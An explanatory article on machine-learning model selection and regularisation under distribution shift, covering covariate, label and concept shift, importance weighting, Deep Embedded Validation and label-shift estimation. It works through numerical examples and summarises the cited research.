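# Using unlabelled data to select and regularise models under distribution shift

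## Distribution shift and the kinds of unlabelled data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model later runs on. For example, a tumour detector may learn from slides from three hospitals and then run in a fourth, or a species classifier may learn from some wildlife cameras' pictures and then sort pictures from other cameras. The *source domain* is the distribution of the labelled training data, and the *target domain* is the distribution of the data the model will run on. Labels for the target domain are often missing because an expert, such as a pathologist or a zoologist, would have to supply them one at a time. Unlabelled inputs are usually much easier to get. Researchers use them to choose among trained models and to change the model that training produces.

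### Training, validation and checkpoints

The training data are pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of an input and its correct label, for instance a photograph and the name of the animal in it. A model $f_\theta$ turns an input into a predicted label, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A loss function $\ell$ measures how bad a prediction is. *Standard training* adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to lower the average loss on the $n$ labelled source examples:

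$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) trains a model by minimising its average loss over the sample. As Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains, this average is a substitute for the risk, the expected loss over the whole distribution, which nobody can compute.

*Hyperparameters* are settings fixed before training starts, such as the step size or the strength of a penalty on large parameters. Developers try many combinations of them and save the model several times during each run, since longer training does not always give a better model. Each saved copy is a *checkpoint*. Sixty-four hyperparameter settings with five saves each make 320 checkpoints, from which developers choose one to use.

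The usual way to choose a checkpoint is to hold back part of the labelled data, often a fifth, as a validation set and measure each checkpoint's accuracy on it. Memorising the training examples does not improve this accuracy, and the validation examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so the score is a reasonable estimate of accuracy on future source data.

Accuracy on held-out source data estimates the wrong quantity when the target domain is different. This can lead to the wrong choice of checkpoint if the shift changes their order, though if every model lost ten points, the best would still be the best. Hanson and Jha (2026), in *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, trained eleven image networks on gut images taken by a swallowable camera, all from one Norwegian hospital, and ranked them again on two datasets from elsewhere. The network that ranked first on the Norwegian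 data also ranked first on German data, but fifth on a test set from Delhi. The network that ranked first on the Delhi data had ranked seventh on the Norwegian data and ninth on the German data. Eleven networks are too few for a precise correlation, but someone who had only the Norwegian ranking could not have known whether its top network would also be the best on a new dataset.

With several source domains, one can simulate the shift by training on all but one, validating on the one left out, and repeating. But source data contain no observations of the target, so the differences among source domains need not resemble the difference between them and the target. Zaveri (2026) tested a leave-one-out rule of this sort in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*. The rule shortlisted 16 of 64 hyperparameter settings by ordinary source validation, then chose the one with the highest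 and most even accuracy on left-out source domains. It beat ordinary validation on five of 14 new target domains and lost on nine, with an average gain of 0.097 percentage points and an uncertainty interval from a loss of about 0.7 to a gain of almost 1.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(y\mid x)\,P(x) = P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies distribution shifts by which of these factors changes.

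Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images differ in brightness and contrast, but the correct label for a pedestrian is unchanged.

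Under *label shift*, the class frequencies $P(y)$ change but the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(x\mid y)$, does not. For example, a disease may become rarer while its symptoms stay the same. Suppose that 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy have a fever. If half of the patients in the training data are sick, a patient with a fever is sick with probability 0.8. If only 5% are sick in the target domain, that probability falls to $0.04/(0.04+0.19)$, or about 0.17. So a model can describe the symptoms of each class perfectly and still give badly wrong probabilities in the target domain.

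*Concept shift* is a change in the correct label for the same input. Soft drinks go by different names in different parts of the United States, so a picture of the same bottle needs a different label in another region. Unlabelled inputs don't help against pure concept shift. Dive into Deep Learning gives an example in which all cats become "dogs" and all dogs "cats" overnight. Every old label is wrong, but the pictures are the same as they would be if no shift had occurred. No method can therefore guarantee anything about a target domain without some assumption about how that domain relates to the source.

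Real shifts seldom involve only one kind of change. For example, the lighting, the background and the frequency of each species all change from one wildlife camera to the next.

### Underspecification

Covariate shift looks like the harmless case, since the correct answers stay as they were. It is harmful when the source data never settled what the correct answers were. Take a training set that consists of red circles with the label A and blue squares with the label B. Two simple rules fit it:

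| Image | In the source data? | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | yes | A | A |
| Blue square | yes | B | B |
| Blue circle | no | B | A |
| Red square | no | A | B |

Both rules get every training image right, and every validation image too, because the validation images are also red circles and blue squares. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance in the source domain. They found that such models can behave very differently in use, even when only the random seed differed between training runs.

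If shape determines the label in the target domain, colour is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it predicts the label in the source domain but not in the target domain. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) measures how strongly a spurious feature is linked to the label in a dataset by the *spurious ratio*, the share of examples that a rule based on that feature labels correctly. The ratio is 1 in the training set above and 0.5, no better than chance, in a target domain where all four kinds of image are equally common.

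Standard training doesn't specifically favour shape, and the network often learns the other rule. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained three different types of network on simple figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. Colour dominated in all three, across ten random starts each. They argue that this happens because colour has a shorter description than shape, and because far more of a network's possible parameter settings implement the simpler rule. Texture can also dominate. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), a small network learned to name one of four shapes from figures whose texture strongly predicted the shape. After ordinary training, it was right on 89.4% of the test images where texture and shape matched, and on 5.6%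 of those where they conflicted.

Medical data have the same problem. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes how many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. The classifier then does worse on untreated patients, for whom detection matters most.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a "structural" failure, in which the spurious feature carries information that the rest of the input lacks. Their example is surgical ink around skin lesions that a doctor had already judged to be cancerous. The doctor may have known things that the photograph does not show, in which case the model with the highest source accuracy has to use the ink, and a better model for the target domain would score *lower* on source validation. With the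 circles and squares, by contrast, a model that is right in both domains is among the top scorers on source validation, but it is hard to tell which one it is.

If we now add 1,000 unlabelled images from the target domain, 250 of each kind, the two rules agree on 500 of them and disagree on the other 500. So if one rule is correct, the other has an accuracy of exactly 50% in this domain. Validation on source data could not have revealed this, but we still can't tell which rule is correct. The labelled training set and the unlabelled images would be the same if the task had been to sort by colour, so any procedure that sees only these data must make the same choice in both cases and be wrong in one of them. A single label on a blue circle would be enough to decide. Lee and colleagues give the example of cows on grass and camels on sand, where one labelled picture of a cow in the desert shows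 whether to go by the animal or the background. Without such a label, choosing between the rules requires an assumption, for instance that the better model is the more confident one on target images.

### Selection and regularisation

*Selection* means picking one checkpoint from a set of finished ones. *Oracle selection* picks the checkpoint with the highest true accuracy on the target, which requires target labels. A *label-free score* ranks checkpoints without target labels, for example by the average confidence of their predictions on unlabelled target images. The literature calls such a score a validator. The *selection gap* is the target accuracy lost by using a label-free score instead of oracle selection.

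*Regularisation* acts earlier. The word covers any term or constraint in training that favours some of the models that fit the labelled data over others. The penalty on large parameters is a regulariser that needs no further data. With a set $U$ of unlabelled inputs the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{source}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\theta;\, U),$$

where $L_{\text{source}}$ is the average loss of standard training, $R$ is a penalty that depends on the model's behaviour on $U$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. $R$ may, for example, punish a model whose prediction changes when someone crops or recolours an unlabelled picture, or one that agrees too often with an earlier model.

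Selection can only choose among the models that training produced, so if all 320 checkpoints sort by colour, even a perfect score will pick a colour rule. Regularisation can produce a shape rule where standard training never would, but it can also push training towards a worse rule. It does not remove the need for selection either, because somebody must still choose $\lambda$. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued in 2021 that a training algorithm is incomplete without its method of model selection. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) takes up this point by tuning every method on source data alone, as a practitioner has to do before deployment.

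### Where unlabelled data come from

How unlabelled inputs can help depends on where they come from. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) introduced WILDS 2.0, a collection of datasets with realistic shifts. It added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight existing labelled datasets and recorded the domain of each example. Two of the eight datasets show how much the supply of unlabelled data can differ. In the first, a model decides whether a small patch of a lymph-node slide contains tumour tissue, and the domains are five Dutch hospitals. In the second, a model identifies the animal in a photograph from a camera trap (a fixed, motion-triggered camera), and each camera is a domain.

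| Data | Hospital slides | Camera traps |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled source data for training | 302,436 patches, 3 hospitals | 129,809 images, 243 cameras |
| Unlabelled, source domain | 1,799,247 patches, the same 3 hospitals | none |
| Unlabelled, target domain | 600,030 patches, 1 hospital | none |
| Unlabelled, other domains | 600,030 patches, 1 hospital | 819,120 images, 3,215 cameras |

Some *source* data are left unlabelled because annotation is expensive. For each hospital, the labelled patches come from ten slides that experts annotated in full, and the unlabelled patches come from 90 other slides. Such data are plentiful, but they contain no information about the shift. In the circles and squares example, they would be more red circles and more blue squares, on which the two rules agree.

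Unlabelled *target* data are the most direct evidence, and they are available when the deployment site is known and already producing data. Hospitals accumulate slides in normal operation, and satellites photograph every country whether or not anyone has surveyed it. A new camera has no images before it is installed, so WILDS 2.0 provides none from the target cameras. Even data from the right place may differ from the cases used to evaluate the model. For example, there is a label shift between the labelled and unlabelled patches from the target hospital. The labelled patches are balanced so that half contain tumour, while the unlabelled patches are drawn at random from whole slides, where roughly 95% of the tissue is normal.

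*Other-domain data* are unlabelled inputs for the same or a similar task from a domain that is neither source nor target. The 3,215 additional cameras are the clearest example. One camera can take 10,000 pictures in a month, and few people can identify the species, so many pictures remain unlabelled. The fourth hospital is another example, although WILDS 2.0 also supplies labels for it, which Sagawa and colleagues used to tune hyperparameters. Researchers can collect such data before they know where the model will run. The data may well contain blue circles and red squares, but these may not be as frequent as in the target domain, and the target may have oddities of its own.

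*Unrelated data* belong to none of the task's classes, or are a different kind of material altogether. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) constructed an example of the first kind in *Agree to Disagree*. The task was to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 4, each of which always had its own colour in training, and the unlabelled images were the digits 5 to 9 in random colours. These images have no correct label within the task, but they break the correlation between colour and shape. Pictures and text from the internet are examples of the second kind, and their supply is practically unlimited. The boundary between unrelated and other-domain data is not sharp. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive, holds tens of thousands of slides of many types of cancer from many hospitals. Some present nearly the same task as detecting breast cancer in lymph nodes, while others have little in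 common with it beyond being microscope images.

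## When unlabelled data determine error on the target domain

In the example of the circles and squares, 1,000 unlabelled target images were not enough to decide between a colour rule and a shape rule. A million would not have been enough either, and the same difficulty arises for any two models that disagree somewhere in the target domain. The argument has four steps:

1. A label-free rule for choosing between two models has nothing to work with except the labelled source data, the unlabelled target inputs and the models themselves.
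2. Imagine two worlds in which all of these are the same and only the correct labels of the target inputs differ. Wherever the models disagree, model 1 is right in one world and model 2 is right in the other.
3. Since the rule starts from the same data, it makes the same choice in both worlds. If it uses random numbers, it makes each choice with the same probability in both.
4. It therefore picks the worse model in at least one world, at least half of the time.

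With two classes, exactly one of the two models is right wherever they disagree. If they disagree on 30% of the target inputs, their accuracies differ by at most 30 percentage points, and by exactly 30 if the same model is right on all of those inputs. Unlabelled inputs therefore limit how much accuracy can be lost by choosing the worse model, but they don't show which model is worse.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved a version of this for training. For any learning algorithm and any amount of labelled source and unlabelled target data, they construct a pair of domains on which the algorithm's target error is at least 50% with probability at least one half. Their proof uses two labellings that are opposite on every target input, so any classifier's errors under the two add up to 1. Similar inputs and a simple rule that does well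 in both domains are enough to prevent this only in combination. The result still holds if the inputs are very similar by a standard measure and each input has the same label in both domains, or if one simple rule does well in both domains but their inputs are far apart.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that estimating a given model's accuracy on the target domain is just as hard as finding a good model. Even if we know the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs perfectly, we can determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if our assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible $P(y\mid x)$ for the target domain. If two remain, consider a classifier that, on inputs where they differ, predicts a label that is less likely under the first than under the second. Its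 error is higher under the first, and we can't tell from the data which of the two is true. The theorem concerns arbitrary classifiers, so a score computed from unlabelled data may still work for the networks that people train if those networks err in some regular way, which would also be an assumption.

### Covariate shift and importance weights

Under covariate shift, labelled source examples show how often a model errs on each kind of input, and unlabelled target inputs show how common each kind is. With $P_S$ and $P_T$ for the source and target distributions, the expected target loss of a model $f$ is

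$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] &= \sum_{x,y} P_T(x)\,P_T(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\\
&= \sum_{x,y} P_T(x)\,P_S(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\\
&= \sum_{x,y} P_S(x)\,P_S(y\mid x)\,\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)
= \mathbb{E}_{S}\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line uses the covariate shift assumption to replace $P_T(y\mid x)$ with $P_S(y\mid x)$. The third multiplies and divides by $P_S(x)$, which works only if every input that occurs in the target domain can also occur in the source domain. The ratio $w(x)=P_T(x)/P_S(x)$ is the *importance weight* of an input. For example, an input that is four times as common in the target domain as in the source domain has a weight of 4.

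Take a task with two classes and two types of input, A and B. In the source domain 80% of the inputs are of type A, and in the target domain 80% are of type B. The weights are $0.2/0.8=0.25$ for type A and $0.8/0.2=4$ for type B.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on type A | 5% | 15% |
| Error on type B | 40% | 20% |
| Source error | 12% | 16% |
| Target error under covariate shift | 33% | 19% |
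| Target error if the labels of type B are reversed | 49% | 67% |

Model 1 has the lower unweighted validation error on source data, but model 2 is much better in the target domain. The weighted source error of model 1 is $0.8\times0.25\times0.05+0.2\times4\times0.40=0.33$, and that of model 2 is 0.19. These are the true target errors, and computing them requires no target labels.

The last row of the table shows a case where the inputs are the same but every correct label of type B is reversed in the target domain. The errors on type B become 60% for model 1 and 80% for model 2, which makes model 1 the better choice. Because the inputs haven't changed, the weights are still 0.25 and 4, and the method still gives error estimates of 33% and 19%.

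Ben-David and colleagues give an extreme example of this. Source inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and their label is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The model must predict 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. The best threshold on the source data is 0.7, with an error of 10%. If the target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1, reweighting moves the threshold to 1. This lowers the target error from 100% to 0 if the labels there are the same as in the source, and raises it from 0 to 100% if they are the opposite.

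Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, used importance weights for model selection. Ordinary cross-validation divides the labelled data into, say, five parts, trains on four, measures the loss on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been held out once. Importance-weighted cross-validation multiplies each held-out loss by $w(x)$ before averaging. If labelled source data are plentiful, a single held-out part is enough.

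According to the argument in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, the weights are needed for model selection even when training could do without them. A flexible enough model might learn the right answer for both type A and type B without weights, but an overly flexible model has a huge variance. Its flexibility therefore has to be chosen, and the ordinary cross-validation score is heavily biased for that choice.

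### Estimating the weights

Nobody can write down $P_S(x)$ or $P_T(x)$ for photographs. Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, avoid modelling either distribution. The usual way to do this is to pool the inputs from both domains and train a second classifier to predict which domain each one came from. This takes no expert labels, since the developers know where they got each input. With $n_S$ source inputs and $n_T$ target inputs, Bayes' rule gives

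$$w(x)=\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}=\frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{P(\text{target}\mid x)}{P(\text{source}\mid x)}.$$

Suppose we have 1,000 source inputs and 500 target inputs from the example above. Type A appears 800 times in the source sample and 100 times in the target sample. A good domain classifier puts the odds that a type A input came from the target at 1 to 8, and multiplying by $1000/500$ gives a weight of 0.25. For type B, the counts are 200 and 400, the odds are 2 to 1, and the weight is 4.

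With real images, the classifier's probabilities are estimates, and the formula is very sensitive to them near 1. With equal sample sizes, a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and a probability of 0.999 gives a weight of 999. The domains are also often easy to tell apart. Each camera trap has its own fixed background, so a network could recognise the source cameras by a tree or a rock that has nothing to do with animals. It would then give nearly all source images a weight near zero, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the few that it misclassified as target images.

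### Overlap and effective sample size

Reweighting source images cannot account for errors on kinds of image that appear only in the target domain. In the circles and squares example, half of the source images are red circles and half are blue squares, while the target domain has equal shares of red circles, blue squares, blue circles and red squares. Red circles and blue squares therefore get a weight of 0.5. Blue circles and red squares would need an infinite weight, but the source contains none. The colour rule and the shape rule both classify every source image correctly, so both have zero weighted error, but one of them is wrong on half of the target images.

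If the source data covered the whole target domain, the weights would average 1 over the source distribution, because $\sum_x P_S(x)\,P_T(x)/P_S(x)=\sum_x P_T(x)=1$. Here they average 0.5, so the source data cover only half of the target domain. The true target error can be anywhere from the weighted error to the weighted error plus the uncovered share, which is between 0 and 50% for either rule. With 99% coverage, the range would be one percentage point wide.

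Without overlap between the source and target inputs, covariate shift can hold without constraining the target labels. Ben-David and colleagues place the source inputs on the odd multiples of a very small number, all with the label 0, and the target inputs on the even multiples, all with the label 1. No input occurs in both domains, so no input changes its label, and any interval contains nearly the same share of both domains. Yet a model that always predicts 0 is always right in the source domain and always wrong in the target domain. They add that giving each missing point a tiny probability would formally restore overlap, but the example would still work because a sample of realistic size would hardly ever contain those points.

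So the amount of overlap matters as well as its existence. A common measure is the *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the example with types A and B, about 800 of 1,000 source examples have weight 0.25 and about 200 have weight 4. The formula gives $1000^2/(800\times0.0625+200\times16)=1000^2/3250$, or about 308. Most of the information about the target error comes from the 200 examples of type B.

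This is a rule of thumb, and it treats a model's errors as unrelated to the weights. Model 1 errs mostly on type B, where the weights are large, so its estimate is less precise than the formula implies. The standard error of the weighted estimate is 3.4 percentage points, against 1.5 points for 1,000 labelled target examples, so the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 190 labelled target examples. That is enough to distinguish errors of 33% and 19%, but not to rank 320 checkpoints if dozens are within two points of the best. In that case, the checkpoint with the lowest estimate will often be one whose error was underestimated by chance.

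For a large sample, the effective size is about $n/\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$, so it shrinks as the average squared weight grows. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* proves learning guarantees for unbounded weights, provided this average is finite. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related, the total sample size needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But it also describes settings in which most of that sample can be unlabelled target inputs, so that the labelled part need be no larger than usual.

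### Deep Embedded Validation

*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed Deep Embedded Validation (DEV), which makes two changes to importance-weighted validation.

One change is a correction for chance. We know that the weights average 1 over the source distribution, but in a finite sample their average will be a little above or below it. If it is above 1, the sample happens to contain too many examples with large weights, and the estimated loss is usually too high as well. A *control variate* is a quantity with a known average that statisticians use to remove this kind of error. With $n$ held-out source examples, weights $w_i$ and losses $\ell_i$, the DEV estimate is

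$$\hat R_{\text{DEV}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\ell_i+\eta\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i-1\right),\qquad \eta=-\frac{\widehat{\operatorname{Cov}}(w\ell,\,w)}{\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(w)}.$$

Suppose that our 1,000 source examples happen to include 220 of type B instead of 200, and that model 1 errs at its usual rates of 5% on type A (39 of 780) and 40% on type B (88 of 220). The plain weighted estimate is $(39\times0.25+88\times4)/1000$, or 36.2%, which is more than three points too high. The average weight is 1.075 and $\eta$ is about $-0.423$, so the correction is $-0.423\times0.075$, or $-3.2$ points. This brings the estimate back to 33.0%.

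In general, the correction multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $w\ell$ and $w$. For model 1, it lowers the standard error from 3.4 to 2.8 points. Kaichao You and colleagues tested the correction on a synthetic regression problem for which they could calculate the weights exactly. The source inputs followed a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the target inputs followed one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. This shift is so severe that 1,000 source examples have an effective size of only about 67. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates from both weighted methods were close to the true target error on average, and DEV's estimates varied much less.

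DEV's other change is to train the domain classifier on the *features* of the model under evaluation instead of on the raw images. Features are the few hundred or thousand numbers that a deep network computes from an image and then uses to predict its class. Many methods of training on unlabelled target data deliberately make the features of the two domains similar, which makes the weights more even and improves overlap. You and colleagues report results on VisDA, where models learn from computer-drawn objects and have to recognise photographed ones. DEV chose a model with 72.4% accuracy, while importance-weighted validation with features from a standard network chose one with 54.7%. But Dinu, Holzleitner and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Parameter Choice Issues in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Aggregation*, later found that four simple ways of combining the candidate models did better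 than either method on at least five of seven datasets.

You and your colleagues call the feature-based estimate unbiased. This is true only if covariate shift holds for the features, so that inputs with the same features have the same distribution of labels in both domains. Suppose a network's features record only the colour of a figure, and half of the figures are red and half are blue in both domains. Every weight is then exactly 1, so the average weight doesn't indicate a problem. The overlap is perfect, but only because the features don't distinguish a blue square from a blue circle. The estimated target error of the colour rule is zero, while its true error is 50% if shape determines the label. Blue figures always have label B in the source domain, but only half of them do in the target domain.

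*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) analyses this loss of information and describes the resulting error as unobservable. The problem is worst for selection, because DEV computes new weights for every checkpoint. If a checkpoint has discarded the information that distinguishes the domains, its error estimate has low variance but may be badly wrong. Checkpoints that keep this information get uneven weights and noisy estimates.

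### Label shift and the confusion matrix

Under label shift, importance weighting needs only one weight per class, $P_T(y)/P_S(y)$, instead of one for every possible image. But without target labels, we cannot estimate $P_T(y)$ by counting the target examples in each class.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, begin with a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for several months the detector flags about 0.1% of patients. In January it flags 5%. Lipton and colleagues ask how common pneumonia is now and whether the detector is still accurate.

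Suppose that on held-out source data the detector flags 60% of the patients with pneumonia and 0.04% of those without it. Under label shift, the sick look the same in January as before, and so do the healthy, so these two rates stay the same. If $q$ is the share of patients who now have pneumonia, then

$$0.05 = 0.60\,q+0.0004\,(1-q),\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{0.05-0.0004}{0.60-0.0004}\approx 0.083.$$

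About 8.3% of the patients have pneumonia, and the detector misses two in five of them, so its overall error has risen from 0.08% to 3.3%. A second detector flags 90% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. Its error on source data is 1.0%, twelve times that of the first detector, but in January its error is 1.7%, about half the first detector's. Label-shift correction can therefore change which model to select, as reweighting did in the example of types A and B.

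With more classes the equation becomes a system of equations. Let $C$ be the *confusion matrix*, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of source examples of class $j$ for which the model predicts class $i$. Then

$$P_T(\hat y=i)=\sum_j C_{ij}\,P_T(y=j).$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the model predicts each class on unlabelled target inputs. $C$ comes from labelled source data, and inverting it gives the target class frequencies. Lipton and colleagues call this black box shift estimation, because it uses only the model's predictions. The method works even if the model is inaccurate or biased, provided that the label shift assumption holds, every class in the target domain also occurs in the source data, and $C$ is invertible. If the model cannot distinguish two classes, their columns in $C$ are identical, and no calculation can recover their separate frequencies.

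A model that can barely tell them apart is almost as bad. If a detector flags 55% of the sick and 45% of the healthy, the denominator in the formula for $q$ is 0.1, and an error of one point in the rate of flagged patients becomes an error of ten points in $q$. Lipton and colleagues bound the error of the estimated class weights $\hat w$ by

$$\|\hat w-w\|^2\le\frac{c}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n}+\frac{k\log m}{m}\right),$$

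with $n$ labelled source examples, $m$ unlabelled target examples, $k$ classes and a constant $c$. The number $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how far the confusion matrix (here in the form that counts each class by its source frequency) is from being impossible to invert. Unlabelled data can shrink only the second term in the brackets.

The first term can be the larger problem. If 0.1% of source patients have pneumonia, 10,000 held-out X-rays include about ten cases, and the 60% figure comes from six of those ten. If the count were five instead of six, the estimate of $q$ would be 9.9%, and if it were seven, the estimate would be 7.1%, however many unlabelled January X-rays there are. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) likewise warns that inverting the matrix may amplify its slight errors.

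*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes an alternative that uses the model's probabilities instead of only its top prediction. It searches for the class weights under which the observed target inputs are most likely, by maximising the average over target inputs of

$$\log\sum_y w_y\,P_S(y\mid x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_y\ge0,\;\;\sum_y w_y\,P_S(y)=1.$$

More confident predictions then get more weight. The method uses the model's predicted probabilities in place of the true $P_S(y\mid x)$, so it depends on those probabilities being right.

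Both methods estimate the class frequencies of whatever unlabelled sample they receive. For the target hospital in WILDS 2.0, they would estimate the frequencies in whole slides, where tumour is much rarer than in the labelled patches used for evaluation.

### Choosing between the assumptions

Covariate shift and label shift each determine the target error, but the two assumptions can give different values for the same data. In the earlier disease example, 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy have a fever. Half of the source patients are sick, so half have a fever. In the target domain, we observe only that 23% have a fever. One model diagnoses everyone with a fever as sick, and another diagnoses everyone as healthy.

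| | Fever rule | Everyone healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 20% | 50% |
| Target error if the shift is a label shift | 20% | 5% |
| Target error if the shift is a covariate shift | 20% | 34% |

Under label shift, a fever rate of 23% means that 5% of the patients are sick, so declaring everyone healthy is wrong for 5%. Under covariate shift, a patient with a fever is still sick with probability 0.8 and one without is still sick with probability 0.2, so 34% are sick and declaring everyone healthy is wrong for 34%. Which model is better therefore depends on the assumption, even though the unlabelled data are the same in both cases. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping bell curves and conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of shift.

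Knowing how the data arise can help identify the type of shift. Lipton and colleagues, following earlier work by Schölkopf and others, associate label shift with tasks in which the model infers a cause from its effects, as in diagnosis, and covariate shift with tasks in which it predicts an effect from its causes. Several checkpoints also allow a partial test of label shift. Each checkpoint has its own confusion matrix, but under label shift all of them should imply the same class frequencies, apart from sampling error. If one implies that 8% of patients are sick and another implies 20%, something other than the class frequencies has changed. Agreement would not prove label shift, however. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, consider the type of shift generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled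 data. Their method does not need to identify it because it uses a little supervision from the target domain, namely two small sets of inputs with known and different shares of the positive class.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured the effect of making the wrong assumption. Their model predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel, partly from how much each customer listens. They lowered recorded listening in one scenario by sampling more customers who really listened less, and in another by simulating a database fault that set the activity of a random half of the customers to zero. They then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the customers who leave without flagging too many who stay.

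| Mean error of the estimated F1 score | Importance weighting | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Database fault | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Both at once | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Importance weighting was almost exact when customers' behaviour had really changed, but worse than doing nothing after the database fault. Customers with a recorded activity of zero had become more common, so the method gave more weight to source customers with zero activity, who really were inactive and likely to leave. But most of the new zeros belonged to people who were still listening. Leest and colleagues also tried a method that matches each target customer to a source customer and copies the label, on the assumption that the recorded inputs have changed and the outcomes have not. Its mean error was 0.05 after the database fault and 0.41 after the real change in behaviour. They propose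 collecting more information about the data pipeline, such as records of failed database operations, so that engineers know which change to correct for.

### Variables that the inputs do not reveal

Importance weighting can also fail when the variable that changed is missing from the inputs. For example, the comment "well done" is praise from a sincere writer and mockery from a sarcastic one. If 90% of the writers are sincere in the source domain and 50% in the target domain, a model that always predicts praise has a source error of 10% and a target error of 50%. The words are identical in both domains, so every weight is 1 and the weighted estimate of the target error stays at 10%. This is a concept shift when the input is only the text, but it would be a covariate shift if the input also included the writer's attitude.

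Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, study this problem for text. They distinguish variables outside the text, such as who wrote it, from information that a human reader would find in the text but that a model loses when it turns the text into numbers. Their starting point is a *doubly robust* estimate, which combines importance weights with a second model $g$ that predicts the loss for each input:

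$$\hat L=\mathbb{E}_T\big[g(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_S\big[w(x)\,\big(\ell(f(x),y)-g(x)\big)\big].$$

The first term averages the predicted losses over the unlabelled target inputs, and the second uses labelled source data to correct for errors in $g$. The estimate is right if either $g$ or the weights are right, but an omitted variable can make both wrong.

The data cannot reveal the size of the resulting bias, but Lin and colleagues bound it in terms of how strong the omitted variables are:

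$$|\text{bias}|\le \rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

The available data are enough to calculate $\sigma^2$, the average squared error of $g$ on the source data, and $\nu^2$, the average squared weight. The other three quantities need an assumption. $C_Y^2$ is the share of $g$'s remaining error that the omitted variables would explain, $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which they would increase the average squared weight, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their effects on the loss and on the weights.

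For "well done", $g$ can only predict the average source loss of 0.1, so $\sigma^2=0.1\times0.9=0.09$, and $\nu=1$ because all the weights are 1. The writer's attitude would explain the loss completely, so $C_Y=1$. It would also change the weights to $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$ for sincere writers and $0.5/0.1=5$ for sarcastic ones, which raises the average squared weight from 1 to 2.78 and makes $C_D^2=1.78$. The changes in predicted loss and in the weights are perfectly correlated, so $\rho=1$. The bound is $\sqrt{1.78\times0.09}=0.4$, exactly the difference between the estimated error of 10% and the true error of 50%.

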